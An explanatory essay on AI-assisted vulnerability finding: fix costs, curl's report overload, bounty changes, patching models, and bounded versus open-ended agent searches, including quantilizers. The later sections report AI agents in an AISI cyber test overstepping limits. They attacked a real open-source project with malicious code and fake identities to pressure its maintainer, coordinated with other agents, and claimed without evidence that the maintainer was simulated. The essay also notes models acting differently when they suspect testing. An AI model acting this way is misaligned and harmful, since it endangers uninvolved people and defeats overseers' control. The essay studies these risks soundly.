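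Attackers can learn about flaws that defenders found by reading the fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A flaw that an attacker had a 1% chance of finding alone can therefore become more dangerous for a while after a defender publishes the fix.

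## Is the limit finding flaws or fixing them?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still do most of the work that follows. If a project already has too few people for that work, more searching may only lengthen its list of unfixed flaws.

### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search into stages. First, someone generates candidate reports and validates them by reproducing each one and removing duplicates. For each genuine flaw, someone then prepares a fix with tests and an explanation. Finally, the software's maintainers, who look after its code, triage the flaw by deciding how urgent it is, then review and release the fix.

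If these four stages cost G, V, R and T in total, and a share s of N candidate reports is genuine, each accepted fix costs

(G + V + R + T) / (N × s).

Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 candidate reports and 20% are genuine.

| Stage | Total cost | Cost per accepted fix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating reports | $10,000 | $50 | 5% |
| Validating them | $50,000 | $250 | 25% |
| Preparing fixes | $80,000 | $400 | 40% |
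| Triage | $60,000 | $300 | 30% |
| All stages | $200,000 | $1,000 | 100% |

If generating reports became free, each fix would still cost $950. If the same $10,000 bought ten times as many reports of the same quality, each fix would cost $955, but 2,000 fixes would bring the total to $1.91 million. Cheaper searching hardly reduces the cost of a fix, and it can leave maintainers with ten times as much work.

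These numbers are invented, and real searches may spend a larger share on generation. Pesoli and colleagues cite a search by Anthropic that cost just under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost about $417 to $833 before anyone outside had checked it. The share of genuine reports also varies. In October 2025, curl's developers finished going through 809 candidate issues from two AI systems, about 15% of which they fixed (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*). At that rate, each fix in the invented example would cost $1,100.

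The formula also leaves out what users spend installing fixes. Stenberg points out that every CVE curl publishes creates work for security teams around the world. If 10,000 organisations each spent an hour on an update, at $100 an hour, the total would be $1 million. Putting many fixes in one release spreads this cost across them, but the flaws found first stay unpatched longer.

Whether $1,000 is a good price depends on how likely attackers are to use the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. If attackers would have used one in every 100 flaws fixed, each of those effectively costs $100,000 to fix. That would be cheap for a browser and expensive for a program with few users. The 1% figure leaves out attacks nobody noticed, and it might have been higher if nobody had fixed the flaws.

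### When the maintainers have no time left

The calculation assumes that maintainers can always handle another report. If they can't, fixing one more flaw means leaving another unfixed, and further searching helps only if it finds more serious flaws for them to fix instead.

Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and always picks the most harmful. Each flaw's harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points.

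| Flaws found per month | Average harm prevented per fix | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 74 | 1,490 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,790 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,980 |

Finding 50 times as many flaws less than doubles the benefit. The reward is concave because the team can't prevent more than 2,000 points of harm. In practice the team would do worse, since assessing 1,000 flaws would take time away from fixing them.

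The case for searching is stronger if a few flaws are far worse than the rest. If one flaw in 500 is catastrophic, a team that finds 20 flaws a month has a 4% chance of finding a catastrophic one that month. At 100 a month the chance is 18%, and at 1,000 it is 86%. Even an overloaded team can set aside other work to fix its most serious flaw. curl's developers were overloaded in September when they received the use-after-free report from Anthropic, but they confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

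### Bad reports, then good ones

A project can be overloaded by wrong reports or by correct ones. In January 2026, most of the reports curl received were wrong, and from March it received too many correct ones.

TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes Stenberg on a week in January that began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31 to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

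By April, Stenberg was writing on daniel.haxx.se that such reports were no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as good as in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May more than one was arriving each day and he was spending nearly all his time on them. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

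It isn't clear how much closing the bounty helped. The quality of reports rose soon afterwards, but AI tools were improving at the same time. The number of reports also rose, even though curl no longer paid for them, so cutting rewards may do little to slow a flood of good reports.

Filtering out the bad reports wouldn't be enough either. In the worked example, validating the 800 false reports costs $40,000, a fifth of the total. A perfect, free filter would reduce the cost of a fix from $1,000 to $800, and maintainers would still have 200 flaws to triage.

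Many reports also have some value even though they don't describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November 2026.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities, but 91% described something that needed fixing. When Stenberg wrote about them, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Many reports included a suggested patch, but a person usually had to write the final fix.

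Such patches are still more help than most projects get. In *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026), Stenberg writes that very few people who report flaws ever help fix them. In the worked example, a finder who sends in raw candidates spends $10,000 and leaves the maintainers with $190,000 of work. If the finder also validates the reports and prepares the fixes, the maintainers' work falls to $60,000. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to do this. They would judge a search by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

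### Bounties that closed or changed

Several larger programmes changed their rules in 2026, for different reasons. The code-hosting company GitHub first began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It then stopped paying cash for reports that led to a fix but had little effect on security, and now sends those researchers branded merchandise instead.

In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty in two. The public programme pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, while a new invitation-only programme pays at least $30,000. Newcomers can submit up to four reports before they must show a good record. Submitting more can still lead to higher rewards, although GitHub tells researchers that "you don't earn more by submitting more". Seven low-severity findings qualify a researcher for an invitation, which raises the reward for a low-severity flaw from $250 to $1,000.

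Google's pause in October was mainly a response to bad reports. Keverenge writes that Google considers the "vast majority" of automated submissions to its open-source bounty invalid. Some of the reports it received earlier in the year described real coding mistakes, but in code that never runs. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain. GrapheneOS, an outside project making a privacy-focused version of Android, says that AI-discovered flaws have also overwhelmed Google and are affecting how it delivers Android fixes. If so, Google is struggling to handle real flaws as well as invalid reports.

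The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund to reward people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped taking reports in the spring. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reports that 80% of its payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% had gone toward fixes. In the worked example, finding and validating make up only 30% of the cost.

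Intel also stopped paying in September, but there is no good evidence that AI was the reason. *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* (Downing, 2026) reports that Intel's bounties appeared to be suspended, with no reason given. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026; "AI has destroyed bug bounties. Even Intel has stopped paying for discovered vulnerabilities") describes the unpaid reporting programme that replaced them. Despite its headline, the article warns against linking Intel's decision directly to AI, because Intel hasn't explained it. People were still reporting flaws without pay, and the new programme listed 25 reports by September 29.

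Antipov also cites figures from HackerOne that are better evidence that fixing is the limit. In the year to March 2026, reports on the platform rose by 76%, and the share that were useful stayed about the same. The number of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew more than 21-fold.

That doesn't necessarily mean companies were fixing flaws more slowly. Suppose a company has a backlog of 40 confirmed flaws, receives 100 a month and can fix 105. If the number arriving rises by 76%, to 176 a month, the backlog grows by 71 a month. After a year it reaches 892, about 22 times its original size, even though the company fixes 105 flaws every month.

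### When attackers multiply on unpatched flaws

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) models finding and patching as separate limits. New flaws appear at a rate γ, and defenders discover each one at a rate δ. A discovered flaw then joins a queue, which the team patches in order at a rate μ. Waiting and patching together take 1/(μ − γ) on average, so the delay depends on the team's spare capacity. If 0.8 flaws appear each week, a discovered flaw takes an average of five weeks to fix when the team can patch one a week, and about six days when it can patch two.

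Meanwhile, attackers find the unpatched flaw too. Each of them attracts others at a rate λ, and uses the flaw and moves on at a rate θ. If λ is larger than θ, the number of attackers grows exponentially at the rate λ − θ. The average number of attacks per flaw is then finite only if

δ > λ − θ and μ − γ > λ − θ.

This is because the chance that defenders still haven't found a flaw after t weeks shrinks as e^(−δt), while the number of attackers grows as e^((λ − θ)t). If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time attract so many attacks that the average is infinite. The same happens with long waits for a patch.

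The first and last rows of the next table match an example from Cosandal and colleagues. The other rows follow from their formula.

| Change | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Attacker growth | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 16 |
| Patching twice as fast | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Both twice as fast | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
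| Both twice as fast, and attackers arrive twice as fast | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.55 | Unlimited |

Doubling the patching rate helps more than doubling the discovery rate because the team was using 80% of its patching capacity to keep up with new flaws. Doubling that capacity makes the unused part six times as large. An overloaded project like curl should therefore gain a lot from more people to fix flaws. In the last row, though, patching is fast enough and discovery is too slow, so a defender who improved only patching would eventually have to search faster as well.

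For a fixed total of δ and μ, the defender does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. This assumes that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching. If discovery takes fewer, as in the worked example, the discovery rate should be somewhat higher than the spare capacity.

The infinite average depends on attackers multiplying for as long as the flaw is open, but real attackers would run out of victims. When Cosandal and colleagues instead model attackers who gradually lose interest, the average is always finite. The model also describes a steady state, in which faster discovery doesn't lengthen the queue because every flaw joins it eventually.

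A sudden improvement in tools is different because it exposes years of old flaws at once. Suppose 100 old flaws turn up while eight new ones arrive each month. A team that can fix ten a month needs 50 months to clear the backlog, but a team that can fix 20 needs just over eight months.

### Between the fix and the update

The queueing model stops counting attacks once the patch is finished, but users are still exposed until they install it. They may be in more danger than before, because an AI model can turn a published fix into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's. Attacks can follow quickly once a flaw is public. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran code on a first victim's system in under four hours, and broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

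A fix can therefore do more harm than good if attackers would probably never have found the flaw. Suppose people will use a program for another five years, and each day a tenth of the unpatched machines install the fix. If attackers can use the flaw from the day the fix comes out, a machine stays exposed for ten days on average. The table compares releasing the fix with leaving the flaw alone.

| Chance per year that attackers find the flaw themselves | Average exposure without a fix | Average exposure with a fix |
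|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 days | 10 days |
| 1% | 45 days | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 5 days | 10 days |

Publishing the fix is the better choice if attackers have more than about a 0.2% chance per year of finding the flaw. If half the remaining machines updated each day, the average exposure would be only two days, and even a flaw that attackers had a 0.1% chance per year of finding would be worth fixing. With faster updates, more of the flaws that searchers find are worth fixing.

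curl has accepted a longer delay to reduce its maintainers' workload. Since October 26, 2026, it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, so a fix can be visible for weeks before the release that contains it. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time. In return, he hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. After each release, people with AI tools already search the published fixes for mistakes and for similar flaws nearby, and he would rather they did so before the release. If the new policy added four weeks of exposure, the break-even chance in the example would rise from about 0.2% to 0.8% per year.

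Keeping flaws secret doesn't always protect users either. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in 2025, 29% came under attack on or before the day their CVE appeared, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

### Flaws that nobody reports

An overloaded project could refuse new reports for a while, or stop scanning its own code. Stenberg objects that not scanning gives attackers time to find the flaws first. This objection is strong when attackers have the same tools, and it also applies to flaws that a project doesn't hear about for other reasons.

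curl's July break from vulnerability reports was a small test. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, writes that the maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had put off. Nothing happened that required an emergency response. He didn't yet know whether the break had helped attackers, though he said it would surprise him.

The month's worth of reports that the maintainers expected in August did not arrive. In *Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. At May's pace, July would have brought more than 30 reports and perhaps five confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of the people who would have sent them may have stopped looking, and others may have found flaws and never reported them, but either way the flaws stayed in the code until someone else found them.

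Stenberg still wants people to search curl's code. He joined Anthropic's scanning programme willingly, and he thinks other people with AI tools would otherwise have found and reported the same 45 problems. But he says curl may reconsider taking part if the scanner keeps turning up flaws as trivial as those.

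## Does open-ended search need an agent with an open-ended goal?

Anthropic's scanner could keep checking curl for years. That search would be open-ended, but no single scan would have to last for years, and no agent would need the goal of always finding one more flaw. The search, the scan and the goal are easy to confuse because "endless" can describe any of them.

| What has no end | Example | What would give it an end |
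|---|---|---|
| The programme | A browser maker searches for flaws for as long as people use the browser | A date or budget after which the search stops |
| A single run | An agent works on one file until somebody switches it off | A limit on time, money or attempts |
| The agent's goal | An agent has to find as many flaws as it can, so every further flaw counts | A target, such as one flaw with a test case that demonstrates it |

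An endless search can consist entirely of short runs with modest goals. Suppose a browser has 50,000 files and its maker can run 500 one-hour jobs a day. In each job, an agent gets one file and stops when it has found a flaw or the hour is up. Checking every file takes 100 days. By then, developers have changed much of the code and better models are available, so the maker starts again.

Capping the goal can slow the search. If an agent needs half an hour to understand a file and half an hour to find each flaw, one long job could find five flaws in three hours, while five separate jobs would take five hours because the agent would have to understand the file again each time. The maker may still prefer separate jobs because they are easier to check and to stop.

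Even a company whose reward is convex can schedule more jobs instead of giving its agents a convex reward. Such a reward would also give an agent a reason to gamble, for instance by risking damage to a system for a small chance of finding several flaws at once.

### Continuous fuzzing

Defenders ran open-ended searches for vulnerabilities long before they had AI agents. Services such as OSS-Fuzz test the same software year after year, using a fuzzer that repeats a very simple process. It alters an input, runs the program on it, and keeps the input if it reached new code. The fuzzer has no long-term plan and can't switch to a different target on its own.

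The individual runs can be short too. A fuzzing service can stop a process after a few hours, save the useful inputs and give them to a new process the next day, so the search builds on its earlier results.

But fuzzers mainly find flaws that cause crashes, so their success doesn't show that short jobs are enough for flaws that take reasoning to find. Mozilla's newer system is better evidence.

### How Mozilla's system works

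Mozilla engineers Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun describe the system in the post that Willison used for the chart of Firefox fixes. Mozilla had experimented with AI code reviews for a few years, using models such as GPT-4, but too many of the reported flaws were false. The results improved greatly once the engineers put a model in a harness, software that lets it run code and see what happens. The model could then test each suspected flaw and drop those it couldn't reproduce.

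In 2026, Mozilla built its harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Engineers first watched the model work and adjusted its instructions, then ran many jobs in parallel once it was working well.

Mozilla chooses a target for each job, usually a file or a function, using human judgement and automated signals. The system starts a temporary virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. It tells the model that the target contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model writes its findings to shared storage.

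The findings then go through the same process as other security bugs. Mozilla removes duplicates of known flaws, and its staff triage the rest. Engineers write and review a fix, and others test it before release. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort in the spring.

The programme continues because people keep choosing targets and starting jobs. They can swap in a better model without changing anything else. Mozilla also planned to scan each code change as developers added it, so the search would continue as long as anyone worked on Firefox.

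This system found about 345 of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Outsiders reported 41, and roughly 37 came from other methods such as fuzzing. Some of the flaws the models found were complex. Triggering the 15-year-old bug, for instance, required combining unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. So a job that starts from one file can uncover a problem that involves many files.

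Mozilla also avoids the need for long attack plans by splitting exploit chains into separate steps. When the model searches for a way out of the sandbox, it is allowed to change the code running inside, as if an attacker already controlled that code, so it only has to find the escape.

Mozilla doesn't usually build a working exploit either. If a test case causes a dangerous kind of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw, and fixes it. A defender doesn't have to assemble a whole exploit chain first, because fixing one flaw in the chain breaks it.

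### The case for agents with more freedom

Mozilla's results don't show how many flaws the system missed, and an agent with more freedom might have found some of them. For example, three features of a program may each look harmless but together let an attacker in, and an agent assigned to only one of them could find nothing to report. XBOW's agents spent six days on their Chrome chain, much longer than most people would allow for a single file.

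Somebody also has to choose the targets, and people tend to search where they already expect flaws. An attacker may do better in the parts of the software that everyone neglects. An agent that could choose its own targets might follow a clue from the browser into a library, then into the operating system. It might also need to persist through hundreds of failed ideas before one worked.

Attackers can use agents with open-ended goals whether or not defenders do. The scans of curl suggest that different ways of searching find different flaws, so a defender who runs only short, fixed jobs might keep missing flaws that a free-ranging agent would find. Agents are also getting better at long attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

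This is a good case for longer runs and a wider choice of targets, but a weaker one for an uncapped goal. AISI's simulated networks have a final target, so an agent can complete one with a long plan and a goal that ends when it reaches that target.

A defender can also give an agent a lot of freedom inside a sealed copy of the system. For example, the agent could spend a week searching all of Firefox, choosing which files to examine, on a machine with no internet connection. It would search much as an attacker's agent would, but it couldn't reach anyone else's computer.

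The best test would have the same model search the same code on the same budget, once in fixed jobs and once with a free choice of targets, but nobody seems to have published one. The indirect evidence is mixed. When Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs, the simplest worked best. But AISI and the security company Irregular found that AI models succeed at more cyber tasks with larger computing budgets. AISI later found that raising the budget also changes how difficult a task agents can solve.

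### One long run or several short ones

A larger budget can be split across several runs. Suppose a software maker has 20 hours of machine time to find one flaw. An agent spends the first hour of each run reading code. In half of all runs, it then pursues a wrong idea and never gives it up, while in the other half it has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in each remaining hour.

| How the 20 hours are divided | Chance of finding the flaw |
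|---|---|
| One run of 20 hours | 49% |
| Two runs of 10 hours | 68% |
| Four runs of 5 hours | 75% |
| Ten runs of 2 hours | 65% |
| Twenty runs of 1 hour | 0% |

Very short runs fail because the agent is still reading when time runs out. A very long run is wasted if the agent started with the wrong idea, and even a run with no limit would succeed only half the time. A programme that kept starting new five-hour runs would eventually find the flaw.

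The best run length depends on the task. If the agent needed ten hours of preparation, every run shorter than that would fail. If it could recognise a dead end and start over by itself, one long run would do about as well as several shorter ones. AISI's finding that larger budgets help is therefore a reason to avoid very tight limits, but not to remove limits altogether.

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer that searches for flaws might count one flaw with a test case as good enough. Once it had found one, it would have no reason to break into more computers to find a hundredth.

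The threshold doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it, though. Suppose 100 plans would each find a flaw, and five of them would damage somebody else's computer. The satisficer would accept any of the 100. It might choose a safe one, but nothing in its goal makes it do so.

A threshold also affects an agent's behaviour only after the agent reaches it. Until then, a satisficer has as much reason to keep trying as an agent with an uncapped goal. If the file contains no flaw, the satisficer could search forever. A defender who uses one therefore needs a second limit on how much the agent may spend without succeeding.

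### Quantilizers

A quantilizer also restricts the choice of plan. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. If the goal leaves out something important, an agent that looks for the very best plan may choose one that does great damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

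A quantilizer starts from a trusted baseline, such as the way professional testers usually work. It ranks the baseline's possible plans by how well they should achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the baseline would use it. With 10,000 equally likely plans and q set at 1%, it would choose among the best 100.

This can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline does h of harm per run on average, a quantilizer therefore does at most h/q on average. Suppose one of the 10,000 plans would do $10,000 of harm and the others none, so that the baseline does $1 of harm per run on average. If the harmful plan is among the best 100, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time and does $100 of harm per run on average. If the harmful plan ranked first, an agent that always chose the top plan would do $10,000 of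 harm every time.

Now let b be the chance that the baseline finds a flaw in one run. Plans that would find it rank highest, so as long as b is no larger than q, the quantilizer finds it with probability b/q. It needs q/b runs per find on average, and each run does at most h/q of expected harm. The limit on harm per find is therefore

(q/b) × (h/q) = h/b.

The baseline needs 1/b runs per find, and each run causes an average harm of h, so its harm per find is also h/b. The next table shows the case where one plan in 10,000 would find the flaw.

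| q | Chance of a find per run | Average runs per find | Limit on harm per run | Limit on harm per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the baseline) | 0.01% | 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The quantilizer can find the flaw in far fewer runs without raising the limit on harm per find. On these assumptions, reducing q below b would only raise that limit, because every run already succeeds when q equals b.

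The real harm may be much lower than the limit. If harmful plans are no more likely than others to rank highly, each run still does $1 of harm on average. At a q of 0.1%, the harm per find would then be $10 instead of $10,000.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that harm is never negative and that somebody knows the baseline's average harm is low. A varied baseline is not necessarily safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that a wide class of decision rules tends to seek power, and analyses quantilizers with a baseline that treats every option as equally likely. Such a baseline gives harmful options a total probability proportional to their number, whereas experienced testers would avoid most of them.

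The quantilizer must also rank plans before carrying them out. This is difficult in a search for flaws, because often the only way to learn whether a plan works is to try it. If an agent tried 1,000 plans to identify the best one, the harm from all 1,000 would count and most of the saving would disappear. Trying them in a sealed copy of the system would avoid much of that harm. Mistakes in the ranking also weaken the guarantee. If only half of the successful plans were ranked in the best 0.1%, the chance of a find would fall from 10% to 5% per run, and the limit on harm per find would double to $20,000.

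Another problem for an endless programme is that b falls as the remaining flaws get harder to find. If b halved after every find, the upper bound on harm per find would rise from $10,000 to about $10 million after ten finds. The expected harm from the search could eventually exceed the value of another fix, even if every agent behaved as designed.

Exploit chains make b very small. Suppose a chain needs three flaws and the baseline has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding each in a run. Its chance of finding all three in a single run is one in a billion, so the limit on harm per chain is a billion times h, even if the longer run is no more dangerous than a short one. If the maker instead searches for one flaw at a time, it needs about 3,000 baseline runs, and the limit falls to 3,000 times h. Searching this way works only if people can recognise a useful link on its own, as Mozilla can with a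 sandbox escape.

### What happened in AISI's July test

In July 2026, AI agents with a bounded goal took harmful actions against people who had nothing to do with their task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve one protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

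In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which went out of bounds in 21% of the 43 runs AISI conducted with it. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe.

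AISI concludes that the agents did these things to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had enough information to solve the task as intended.

One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. Treating an endless search as a series of short jobs therefore works only if the jobs are independent. The quantilizer calculation also depends on this independence, because it adds up the harm from each run as if no run could make the next one more dangerous.

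### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulated responses so nothing the model did could reach the real internet. In a long task, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from such a summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

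With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the investigators questioned it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Operators usually put such instructions in their own prompt, where they might work better than in a summary.

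The replays also suggest that long runs risk carrying early mistakes into later work. The original summary, for example, used words such as "persona" for real people. As the replays went on, Mythos 5 also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had no good evidence for this. Starting a new run without the old notes would remove such mistakes, but some work would have to be repeated.

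Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each starting after earlier attempts to solve a challenge had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
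| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The low rates may understate the risk. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so they might act differently elsewhere. When GPT-5.5 held back, it did so mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacks were easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra went out of bounds more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

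### Limits on goals and limits on scope

The incident happened even though the agents' goal was capped. They had to retrieve one flag, and nothing suggests that they were trying to collect more. Because they hadn't retrieved it yet, the cap gave them no reason to stop. An uncapped goal could have made matters worse by giving an agent a reason to continue after it succeeded.

Stopping agents after a set amount of failed effort would probably have helped more. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and stopping it earlier could have prevented some of them. Operators could also let agents report that they found no permitted solution, and accept that as a result. AISI didn't test either change, so their effects are uncertain.

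The large differences between models suggest that an agent's training matters more than the ceiling on its assigned goal. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, even when the evidence was against it. This is a hypothesis, since they had little information about the training. The suspected problem resembles the one quantilizers are meant to solve, where strong selection for success also selects for harmful ways of succeeding. If professional testers attacked an outsider in one run in 100,000, a quantilizer that picked at random from the best 1% of their plans would do so in at most one run in 1,000.

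Explicit limits on scope helped in the replays, where the instruction not to attack reduced the rate of attempted attacks from 100% to 12%, but that is still far too high for a system that runs every day. Even at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one attempt, and the browser maker with 500 jobs a day would complete that many in two days. The scenarios were unusually likely to provoke attacks, so the rate for an agent reading one source file is probably much lower, but an endless programme gives even a rare failure many chances to occur.

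Technical limits on scope would have mattered most, because an agent without internet access couldn't have contacted the maintainer. AISI (2026) now argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

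Such limits barely hinder an agent that only has to read code and run test cases. In one of Mozilla's jobs, the model needed a malicious server that looks up website addresses, and it simulated one by intercepting Firefox's requests. The limits are a greater hindrance in a test of a company's live systems, where a real attacker might go through a supplier or deceive an employee. AISI had similarly allowed internet access because a human attacker would have had it.
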